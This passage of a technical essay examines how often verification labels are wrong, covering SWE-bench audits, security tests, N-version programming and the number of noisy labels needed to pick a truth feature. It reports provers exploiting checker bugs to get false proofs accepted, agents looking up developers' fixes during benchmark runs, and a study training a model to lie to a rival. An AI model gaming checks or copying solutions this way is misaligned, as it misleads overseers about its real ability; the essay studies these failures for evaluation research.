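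Many of those 500 tasks still had faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of them, or 27.6%. OpenAI picked these 138 because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault the engineers reported.

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
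|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details of one particular solution | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they check features that the description does not request | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| Any of these | 82 | 59.4% |

The `get_annotation` task has tests that are too narrow. OpenAI's example of tests that are too wide comes from a task about a function in the algebra library SymPy. The developers fixed three separate issues with the function at once, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

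The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks. If a task's tests reject correct patches, models will keep failing it, so such tasks were much more likely to end up among the 138. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Even that is well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

The audit also provides little evidence about false accepts, because its tasks were chosen from those that o3 often failed. Tests that accept wrong patches make a task easier to pass, so most tasks with such tests would have been outside the sample.

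Some models pass overly narrow tests because they remember the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, a solution passes only if it includes a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework the task comes from. For tasks like this, a "correct" label partly reflects whether the model had seen the developers' solution.

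### Wrong fixes that pass

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's tests on 877 patches that three AI tools had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the benchmark. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed tests that the developers' fix passed.

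Even a project's full set of tests is finite, so the researchers also had a language model try to write new tests on which the AI patch and the developers' fix would give different results. It succeeded for 260 of the patches (29.6%). A patch can give a different result without being wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimated that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong. The true share could be considerably higher, because they counted none of the undecided patches as wrong.

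Half of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else. In one task, creating an ordinary point in SymPy with a certain setting off caused an error, which wrongly said that the coordinates were imaginary numbers. The AI patch skipped the check for imaginary numbers whenever the setting was off. This removed the false error but also allowed points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

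Yu and colleagues generated extra tests for the same benchmark and concluded that the original tests were inadequate for 26 of the 500 tasks. On those 26 tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. This rate covers only tasks with known gaps in their tests, so it cannot be compared directly with the 11%.

They also found errors that arose after the tests had run. SWE-bench extracts the results from a text log, and its parser misread some logs, for example when a test's entry spanned two lines. Correcting the parser exposed 79 wrong patches that had been labeled as passing, almost as many as the new tests had found.

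*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a more aggressive method, in which an AI system writes plausible but wrong patches and then writes tests to catch them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of this research, the added tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed before. However, the researchers first had to revise or remove added tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the developers' fixes. Some of the 2,184 patches may therefore be correct, like many of the short programs that failed extra tests in Zhang's study.

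For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review patches for 95 tasks from three SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 265 AI patches that had passed the tests, 31 AI patches that had failed, and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know who had written each patch.

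The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68%, and estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. This is much higher than the other estimates because maintainers require more than working code. They rejected some working patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. A passing test is therefore a poor label for "this patch is good enough to use" and a better one for "this patch resolves the issue".

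The 31 failing patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them. Several things could explain the apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit. With one case in 27, the true share could be as high as 19%. The maintainers' strictness would also have hidden some false rejects. And a patch that fails a faulty test can still be wrong for another reason, particularly if it comes from one of the weaker models in METR's sample.

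### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI published its February audit, it recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The next day, the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the required behavior. For example, one task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address.

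Another task came from flipt, a project whose developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" work like "is one of". They later fixed this, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the fix. According to those tests, "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" is false, so a program that handles the operator correctly fails, while one that repeats the mistake gets the expected result.

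In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of all public tasks, whereas the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified is a share of only the tasks that models tended to fail.

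The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and tasks with weak tests produce fewer failures.

These percentages are not error rates for labels, because a faulty task does not give every patch the wrong label. The startup Datacurve tried to measure the label error rate, and reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests produced 8% false accepts and 25% false rejects. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, from May 2026, gives the figures as 8.5% and 24% and describes the method. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, had ten AI configurations attempt each task three times, and used a language model to judge whether the patches worked.

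It is unclear what these percentages are shares of. VentureBeat describes 8.5% as the share of wrong patches that passed and 24% as the share of correct patches that failed. But it also says that 32% of all verdicts were wrong, and an overall error rate cannot be higher than both of the rates it averages. Since the two figures add up to about 32%, they may be shares of all patches. In that case, the tests rejected more than 24% of the correct patches.

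Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the audit to promote its own benchmark, DeepSWE. The same kind of judge found error rates of only 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. OpenAI's later audit supports the finding that false rejects are common in SWE-bench Pro, but nobody has independently confirmed the exact rates.

Datacurve's audit also found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had looked up the developers' fix in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed, which was possible because SWE-bench Pro gave the agents access to the project's full version history. This copying matters for measuring a model's ability, but it does less harm to the labels discussed here, because a working patch still works if the model copied it.

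### Errors in security tests

A program can do everything its users want and still let an attacker in, so some projects have separate security tests. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared the security tests developers had written when they fixed a vulnerability with tests an AI system wrote for the same code. The researchers removed the affected feature from each project and had AI agents write it again. This produced 2,450 new versions that passed the ordinary tests, across 347 tasks.

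The two sets of tests agreed on 2,271 versions, and the researchers treated the shared result as correct. They disagreed on the other 179, so one set had to be wrong. To find out which, Claude Opus devised an attack that worked on the original vulnerable code and failed on the developers' fix, then tried it on the new version. The researchers checked 33 of Claude's decisions by hand and overturned two.

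The last two rows of this table follow from the counts in the first two.

| | Developers' tests | AI-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| Secure versions rejected | 106 of 635 (16.7%) | 18 of 635 (2.8%) |
| Vulnerable versions accepted | 30 of 1,815 (1.7%) | 25 of 1,815 (1.4%) |
| Share of "secure" labels that are wrong | 5.4% | 3.9% |
| Share of "vulnerable" labels that are wrong | 5.6% | 1.0% |

The developers' tests accepted only 1.7% of the vulnerable versions, but there were nearly three times as many vulnerable versions as secure ones, so 5.4% of the tests' "secure" labels are wrong.

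Of the 106 false rejects by the developers' tests, 68 came from tests that require some detail of the original fix. For example, markdownify converts web pages to a plain-text format and marks a level-3 heading with three # signs. An attacker could ask for a heading of level 9,999,999 and make the program produce millions of characters. The developers' fix treats every level above 6 as level 6, and their test requires a level-10 heading to come out as level 6. Four of the AI agents' versions print such a heading as ordinary text, which stops the attack just as well, but all four failed the developers' test. The AI-written tests check only that the output stays short, so they accepted all four.

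Of the 30 false accepts by the developers' tests, 23 came from tests that try only one attack or one route into the program. For example, one test tries to link an account while logged out. It accepted a version that blocks this but lets any other logged-in user link the account.

The AI-written tests had a different weakness. In 14 of their 25 false accepts, the test could not have detected the vulnerability, often because it replaced the vulnerable part of the software with a stand-in. For instance, one test used a fake web client that never follows redirects, although the vulnerability was in how the program followed them. Nine of the 14 came from one project.

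Tests that check for harm seem more reliable than tests that check for a particular response. The researchers classified each set of tests without looking at its verdicts. Among the AI-written sets, 87% mainly checked that the attack had no effect, compared with 48% of the developers' sets. The developers' sets that mainly checked for this rejected 12.0% of secure versions, while those that looked for the outcome of the original fix rejected 20.7%. That does not explain the whole difference, because even a test that mostly checks for harm may contain one overly specific requirement.

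Wang and colleagues were evaluating their own system, and their method cannot detect a mistake that both sets of tests share, so a vulnerable version that both accept counts as secure. They also had to discard 36 versions that were recorded as passing even though a security test had failed. In most cases, the grading program had misread the test output, much as SWE-bench's had. They found these versions only by searching every log for the original result.

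## What the cases share and where they differ

A wrong label looks just like a right one, whichever part of the process failed. The failures differ in how common they are, whether they label false statements true or true statements false, and how many labels a single fault can affect.

| Failure | Direction of error | Best available rate | Labels one fault can spoil | What has caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
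| Kernel bug | Mostly false accepts | Probably below 1 in 100,000 for Mathlib's theorems, which people wrote in good faith | Every false claim, if the prover exploits the bug | AI-assisted searches of kernels; a separate checker (Rocq, 2014) |
| Unchecked proof | False accepts | 1 in 439 of DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs; probably over half of its small model's PutnamBench proofs in one mode | Every claim on which the trick works | People reading suspicious proofs; `#print axioms` |
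| Misformalization | Both | About 20% of miniF2F's original statements; perhaps a few percent of recent models' translations from textbooks | Usually one, but many if the error is in a shared definition | People and AI models comparing the two statements; disproofs |
| Tests too weak | False accepts | At least 4.4% of a sample of accepted AtCoder programs; about 11% of passing AI patches in SWE-bench Verified | Every program with the same mistake on that task | New tests; comparison with other programs; code review |
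| Tests too strict | False rejects | 16.7% of secure programs in the AuraForge study of developers' security tests | Every correct program that solves that task in an unexpected way | People reading the tests; tests that check only for harm |

The 11% is a share of the patches that passed, while the 16.7% is a share of the programs that should have passed. Because the denominators differ, the table can't show whether weak or strict tests do more damage.

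### Rare faults and common ones

Kernel bugs and mistranslated statements can produce the same average error rate, but they differ mainly in how the errors are distributed. Suppose each of 1,000 false claims has a 1% chance of a translation error that makes it provable. About 10 claims will get the wrong label. Now suppose the translations are perfect, but there is a 1% chance that the prover uses a kernel exploit on every claim. The expected number of wrong labels is again 10, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000.

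The exploit would be easier to notice, since the kernel would also accept planted claims known to be false. Scattered translation errors are harder to find, since a random sample of 50 labels would contain no wrong ones about 60% of the time.

Better kernels do not reduce translation errors. If 2% of the formal statements have the wrong meaning, running five kernels instead of one leaves that 2% unchanged, even if one of the five has been proved correct. That rate is also about 2,000 times the estimated upper limit for kernel bugs in Mathlib. For honest proofs, people with limited time should spend most of it reading the statements.

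Adding a good kernel rarely causes valid proofs to be rejected. Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, runs 36 proof checkers on the same files. In late November 2026, Lean's official kernel accepted all 150 valid proofs there and none of the 97 invalid ones. Nanoda and lean4lean also accepted no invalid proofs, but Nanoda gave no verdict on two valid ones and lean4lean rejected seven.

Adding tests is riskier, because every new test needs an expected result, which may be wrong or too specific. About half of the apparent false accepts in Zhang's experiment were not real. But stronger tests can reduce both kinds of error. In the AuraForge study, the AI-written security tests produced fewer false accepts and fewer false rejects than the developers' tests.

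### Does a second check fail independently?

Suppose two checks each accept 1% of wrong claims. Out of 10,000 wrong claims, the first check accepts 100. If the second accepts 1% of those 100, one wrong claim passes both, a joint rate of 0.01%.

This calculation assumes that the second check is as accurate on the 100 claims the first wrongly accepted as on the others. If it accepts 30 of them, the joint rate is 0.3%. If the two checks always make the same mistakes, the joint rate stays at 1%. Requiring claims to pass both checks also increases false rejects, since two checks that each reject 1% of correct claims can together reject up to 2%.

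Engineers argued about the same assumption in the 1980s. Some aircraft and railway systems ran two separately written programs and compared their results, a method called N-version programming. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*).

Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To enter the experiment, it had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their output with that of a trusted program. They counted a failure if any of 241 results differed.

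The programs were good, with an average failure rate of 0.07%. Six never failed, but the other 21 contained errors even though they had passed 200 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

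The published counts also show that when one program failed on an input, another program chosen at random failed on it about 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.07% for all inputs. The 1.8% figure matters most for a second check.

Some of the joint failures came from mistakes that several programmers made. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had revised after problems in an earlier experiment. Shared teaching is also an unlikely explanation, because every common fault they had analysed involved programs from both universities.

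### The replies to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a co-inventor of N-version programming, and three former students objected that the experiment had measured a casual class project. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, programmers removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of these faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the rival study had counted identical faults instead of measuring joint failures. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as often happened in their experiment. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. One of the critics took part in that experiment, which also rejected independence. This answers the complaint about method well, but all of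 these studies used students and fairly small programs, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Redundancy reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's data. A majority vote among three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single program. That is an 18-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently.

AI-written programs show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The specification called for the smallest circle containing three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. Voting in groups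 of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the worst group still failed 419 times.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among three programs gave only 43% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and 27% when all three came from the same model. Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest ones allowed. Many of the models were small or old, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

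### Three ways to break the calculation

When two checkers share code, such as the GMP arithmetic library, a bug in that code can go undetected by both. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation" for this reason.

Proof checkers with separate code can still make the same errors. Nine of the 36 checkers on Lean Kernel Arena accepted at least one invalid proof. They made 29 false accepts, a little under 1% of verdicts on invalid proofs. If these errors were independent, we would expect about four cases of two checkers accepting the same invalid proof. There are 29 such cases, 15 of them from a single proof that six checkers accepted. Some of the checkers appear to be versions of the same program, but 23 cases remain without those pairs.

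The choice of test proofs probably explains part of the excess, since some began as exploits against real kernels. Different programmers may also overlook the same things. *Lean4Lean* notes that soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer did not consider that something could go wrong.

Proof checkers and test suites can both repeat errors in a shared specification. Two kernels that receive the same mistranslated theorem will both correctly accept its proof, so their joint error rate is the translation error rate. Two test suites may take their expected outputs from the same faulty program, or be based on the same misreading of an ambiguous task. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as the programmers. They cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures.

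The two bugs behind the false Collatz disproof might rarely have affected the same proof by chance, but someone built this proof to exploit both.

Even blind search can get an invalid proof past two independent checks. If 1 in 10,000 invalid proofs passes both, a model that makes 10,000 independent attempts to prove a false claim has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. A model that learns from its failures should have a higher chance.

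The dependence between two good checks is also hard to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Labels do not have to be that reliable, but to show with 95% confidence that two checks have a joint false-accept rate below 0.01%, someone would still have to try about 30,000 wrong claims and find that none passed both.

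### Which errors are random?

Here, a label error counts as random if its occurrence is unrelated to the value of any candidate truth feature. Such an error can still be repeatable. For example, a program might always misread test results that span two lines, but a candidate feature is unlikely to depend on the layout of a log file. Random errors mainly increase the number of labels needed, whereas systematic errors can favour a wrong feature.

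None of the audits compared wrong labels with the predictions of candidate features, so the evidence for sorting the errors is indirect and comes from how the errors arose.

Label errors caused by misread logs, missing software and renamed library items can probably count as random, because their causes have little to do with whether a claim is true or whether people believe it. Errors from time and memory limits are less safe to treat as random, because they mostly affect long calculations, and a feature that tracks difficulty could predict them. Kernel bugs so rarely affect proofs that weren't written to exploit them that it hardly matters how they are classified.

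Exploits by a trained prover are systematic, because the prover uses them mainly on claims it cannot otherwise prove, as DeepSeek's small model seems to have done. A feature that represents "the checker will accept this" would match all the resulting labels, including the wrong ones.

Translation errors are probably a mixture at first, and some, such as using the wrong type of number, may have little to do with how plausible the claim is. Human review then removes the errors that people notice. The language model that Zhao and colleagues tested also missed most of the errors that experts had missed. Review therefore lowers the error rate, but the remaining errors are more likely to look right to both people and models. Treating them as random would be unsafe when one of the candidate features is human opinion.

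The same goes for wrong programs that pass weak tests. The shared mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment survived testing because they were subtle, and strong AI reviewers had trouble recognizing wrong programs written by strong models.

When a test is too strict, the effect of its wrong labels depends on which features are being compared. Suppose a test rejects a working patch because a function has an unexpected name. An experienced programmer would probably still judge the patch correct, so the wrong label counts equally against a feature that tracks truth and one that tracks human opinion. But it favours a feature that tracks whether a patch resembles the developers' original fix, which some models remember from training.

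Someone with a sample of audited labels could test directly for systematic errors. Suppose the audit finds 40 wrong labels, and a survey shows that popular opinion is wrong on 10% of the claims in the sample. If the labelling errors are unrelated to popular opinion, about 4 of the 40 should be on claims that popular opinion gets wrong. If 20 are, the errors favour a feature that tracks what people believe.

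## How many labels are needed when errors are random

If label errors are random, extra labels can make up for them. Suppose someone has K candidate features and n labelled claims, and a share e of the labels is wrong. They choose the candidate whose answers match the most labels.

Let a be a candidate's accuracy, the share of claims on which it is actually right. The candidate matches a label when both are right, which has probability a(1 − e), or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e. Its expected share of matches is therefore

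a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect candidate matches 90% of them on average, and a candidate with 80% accuracy matches 74%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. Random errors multiply every gap by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong, so the expected order of the candidates stays the same as long as e is less than half. When e is exactly half, every candidate matches 50% of the labels on average, and the labels contain no information.

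*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) proves that this method, choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements, works if the errors are independent and affect fewer than half the examples. The paper's example is a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers from luggage searches that sometimes give the wrong result. The proof assumes that one of the rules is exactly right. If no candidate feature is perfect, the method finds one close to the best on the list.

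### How many labels are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent quantities is likely to fall from its expected value. To apply it, compare the best candidate with a rival whose accuracy is lower by g. Give each label a score of +1 if it matches only the best candidate, −1 if it matches only the rival, and 0 otherwise. The expected average score is (1 − 2e)g. The rival can draw level or overtake only if the actual average is zero or less, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of this is at most

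exp(−n(1 − 2e)²g²/2)

There are at most K − 1 such rivals, so the chance that any of them wins is at most K − 1 times as large. To keep that chance below d, it is enough to have

n ≥ 2 ln((K − 1)/d) / ((1 − 2e)²g²)

The table applies this to five candidates, a gap of 20 points and a 5% chance of a wrong choice.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Labels that are always enough | Labels that are enough if the best candidate is always right |
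|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 20 |
| 10% | 343 | 53 |
| 30% | 1,370 | 261 |

The numbers in the middle column are sufficient, but the right column shows that they can be much larger than necessary. If the best candidate is perfect and the labels are correct, a rival with 80% accuracy matches all n labels with probability 0.8ⁿ. With four such rivals and 20 labels, the probability that at least one matches every label is at most 4 × 0.8²⁰, or 4.6%. When each label is wrong with probability e, a similar bound replaces 0.8 with 0.8 + 0.4√(e(1 − e)).

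The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidates, K, because K appears inside a logarithm. For the 1,024 candidates that Burns considered, the general formula gives 497 labels without errors and 776 with 10% errors, a little over twice the numbers for five candidates. The best candidate's lead matters much more, and if it is 5 points instead of 20, the formula gives 3,506 labels for five candidates even without errors. A mistaken choice between such similar candidates would do less harm, though.

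The formula requires an estimate of the error rate e. Angluin and Laird point out that a perfect candidate disagrees with a label only when the label is wrong, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates is an estimate of e. If no candidate is perfect, this estimate tends to be too high, and the formula then gives more labels than necessary. But the estimate can be far too low if the errors match one of the candidates.

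### Only disputed claims help

A label on a claim where two candidates agree adds the same amount to both scores, so only labels on disputed claims can separate them. Suppose one of the two candidates is always right, and each is equally likely to be that one. A label on a disputed claim matches the right candidate with probability 1 − e and the wrong one with probability e. Each such label therefore multiplies the odds that the candidate it matches is the right one by (1 − e)/e.

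If 1% of labels are wrong, this factor is 99, so a lead of one label gives odds of 99 to 1. If 10% are wrong, the factor is 9, so a lead of two gives 81 to 1 and a lead of three gives 729 to 1. If 30% are wrong, a lead of six is needed to pass 99 to 1. Opposing labels cancel, so a score of 7 to 4 is as convincing as 3 to 0. Labeling a disputed claim until one side leads by three takes about 4 labels on average at a 10% error rate, and reaching a lead of six at 30% takes about 15.

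Ten labels can therefore be enough even if two are likely to be wrong. If all ten are on disputed claims and the error rate is 20%, the wrong candidate scores higher than the right one about 0.6% of the time and ties with it about 2.6% of the time.

Choosing between imperfect candidates takes more labels. Suppose the better candidate is right on only 90% of the disputed claims. With 10% label errors, a label favours it 82% of the time instead of 90%. Each label in its favour then multiplies the odds by about 4.6 instead of 9, and the lead needed to pass 99 to 1 rises from three labels to four.

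Finding disputed claims requires no labels, only running every candidate on a large set of unlabelled claims and comparing the answers. If two candidates disagree on one claim in 20, choosing claims at random wastes 19 labels out of 20. But the disputed claims may be unusually hard, and the error rate can be much higher on hard claims, as it was with DeepSeek's small prover. The value of e in these calculations should therefore come from an audit of disputed claims.

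*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports what happens when the training labels include no disputed claims. The model Gemma-2-9B was told a secret bit (0 or 1) and learned through rewards to tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. The paper first trained a probe to detect the bit using only conversations with the ally, where the rewarded answer always matches the bit. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

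In conversations with the rival, the probe scored 0.006 at detecting the true bit, so it was almost perfect at detecting the answer the model should give. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with about twice as many labels, scored 1.000. In another experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes each classified every held-out conversation with the ally correctly, but in conversations with the rival, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

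### When false accepts and false rejects differ

So far, we have assumed that labels on true and false claims are equally likely to be wrong. Real checks often mislabel one kind of claim more than the other, and this can change the ranking of the candidate truth features.

Given 100 true claims and 100 false ones, a checker that never accepts a false claim but rejects 40% of the true ones would label 60 claims "true" and 140 "false". Candidate A is better than candidate B on the true claims but worse on the false ones.

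| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on true claims | 100 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Right on false claims | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Actual accuracy | 90% | 87.5% |
| Agreement with the labels | 70% | 73.5% |
| Balanced accuracy, measured with the labels | 78.6% | 76.8% |

A is more accurate, but B agrees with more labels because accuracy on true claims gets 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 of its normal weight, while accuracy on false claims keeps its full weight. In the AuraForge study, developers' security tests failed 16.7% of secure programs and passed 1.7% of vulnerable ones. If those tests supplied the labels, a candidate's mistakes on vulnerable programs would count about 1.45 times as much as its mistakes on secure ones.

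This reversal can happen only if each candidate is better on one kind of claim. A candidate that is at least as good as its rivals on both kinds keeps its expected lead as long as both error rates are below 50%. A perfect truth feature would therefore still come first.

Balanced accuracy avoids the problem. It is the average of two shares: how many of the claims labelled "true" the candidate calls true, and how many of those labelled "false" it calls false. Suppose a share p of the "true" labels and a share q of the "false" labels are wrong. If the errors depend only on whether a claim is true, the measured balanced accuracy is

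½ + (1 − p − q) × (actual balanced accuracy − ½)

The factor 1 − p − q is the same for every candidate, so their order stays the same if p and q add up to less than 1. In the example, p is 0 and q is 40/140, so A's actual lead of 2.5 points becomes a measured lead of 1.8.

Menon and colleagues studied errors of this kind in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015). *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) builds on that work and shows that a model can learn from such labels by optimizing balanced accuracy or AUROC, without estimating the error rates. If few of the claims are true, though, the candidate with the best balanced accuracy may not have the best ordinary accuracy.

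Someone who knows the error rates can instead correct the scores with the method from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan and colleagues, 2013). According to *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024), the corrected score equals, on average, the score correct labels would give. In the example, a match with a "true" label counts as 1.67 and a mismatch as −0.67, while a match with a "false" label counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0. Averaged over all 200 claims, this gives 90% for A and 87.5% for B, their actual accuracies. The corrected scores are only as accurate as the estimated error rates, and the larger weights make the scores vary more in small samples.

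Errors may also depend on the individual claim, for instance if hard theorems are mistranslated more often. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, for a broad range of such errors, maximizing AUROC on labels that contain errors still leads to the best possible scoring rule. This result does not guarantee the right order among a few imperfect candidates.

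### Errors that come in batches

Hoeffding's inequality also requires the labels to be independent, but label errors often have a common source, such as a mistaken definition that affects 20 theorems. In the AtCoder audit, 123 of the 125 programs with a wrong expected output came from one problem.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the cost. If n labels come in groups of m, and the scores of two labels in the same group have correlation r, the labels are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

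n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5, 200 labels in groups of 20 are equivalent to 200/10.5, or about 19, independent labels. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces the 200 to about 103. Smaller groups reduce the loss considerably, so at a correlation of 0.5, 200 labels in pairs are equivalent to about 133 independent labels.

In a study of apparent false accepts, Zhang estimated that about 48% of 2,821 programs were really wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. If the programs had been independent, the interval would have been less than 4 points wide. Its actual width of 25 points is about what 60 independent programs would give.

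It is therefore better to take one or two claims from each of many textbooks or software projects than to take hundreds from a few. People who already have grouped labels can treat each group as one unit when they calculate uncertainty. Neither precaution helps if a prover uses the same kernel exploit in every group.

### Experiments with randomly reversed labels

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that decide whether a model's answer is faithful to a source text, then scored the same detectors again after reversing 15% of the test labels at random. Their results, in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, provide a direct check of the agreement formula, e + (1 − 2e)a, which gives the predictions in the table.

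| Detector | Accuracy with original labels | Predicted with 15% reversed | Measured with 15% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 74.9% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| Judge shown a few examples | 73.8% | 66.7% | 65.6% |
| Judge with an optimized prompt | 71.8% | 65.3% | 64.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 72.7% | 65.9% | 60.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 75.7% | 68.0% | 57.8% |

The formula is correct to within about a point for the three judges, and their order stays the same. It fails for the other two detectors, and SelfCheckGPT drops from first place to last. This is probably because the judges answer yes or no, while the other two give scores that need a threshold. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. If they chose it again using the reversed labels, the detectors' answers changed too, and the formula no longer applies. When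 comparing candidate features, fixing each feature's threshold before looking at the labels avoids this problem.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic about choosing with wrong labels. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they trained probes on 113 datasets, some of which contained true and false answers, and reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels. In several other experiments they chose among probing methods by performance on a validation set, but they did not do so here because they thought corrupted validation labels would make the choice arbitrary.

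Their caution makes sense for methods that perform almost equally well. If two methods differ by 2 points and 30% of the labels are wrong, the general formula calls for about 94,000 labels to keep the chance of error at 5%. Their validation sets had about 200 examples at most. Truth and popular belief should be much easier to tell apart, at least on claims chosen because the two differ.

Detector training can also tolerate many random label errors. *HaluNet* (2025) describes a detector that uses a model's internal signals to predict whether its answer is wrong. With no added label errors, the detector's AUROC was 0.827 on questions answered by Llama3-8B. Reversing 5%, 10% or 20% of the training labels gave 0.818, 0.824 and 0.819, and reversing 30% gave 0.791. The differences up to 20% are small enough to be chance, since the first figure comes from one run and the others from three each.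 The original labels came from a language model and already contained some errors, so the true error rates were probably higher.

Random errors can still do harm. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared two equally accurate sets of labels as examples in a model's prompt. One set came from the model, and the other contained random errors. The model did substantially better with its own labels, perhaps because they fitted what it had already learned about the task.

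Training a truth probe from scratch usually takes more labels than choosing one from a short list. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) measured how many labels training takes, using true and false statements such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army". With a million labels, a probe that reads every layer reached an AUROC of 0.82 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.944 on one with 72 billion. The probe needed about 8,200 labels on the small model and 240 on the large one to get halfway from guessing to its best score. On the large model, halfway is an AUROC of only about 0.72. A simpler probe, which reads one layer at the last word, approached its best score with fewer labels.

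## When errors favour a wrong candidate

The calculations so far assumed that label errors are unrelated to what any candidate predicts. Suppose instead that one candidate represents "the checker would accept this". It agrees with every label from that checker, including the wrong ones, so the candidate that represents truth can at best tie with it, however many of those labels are used.

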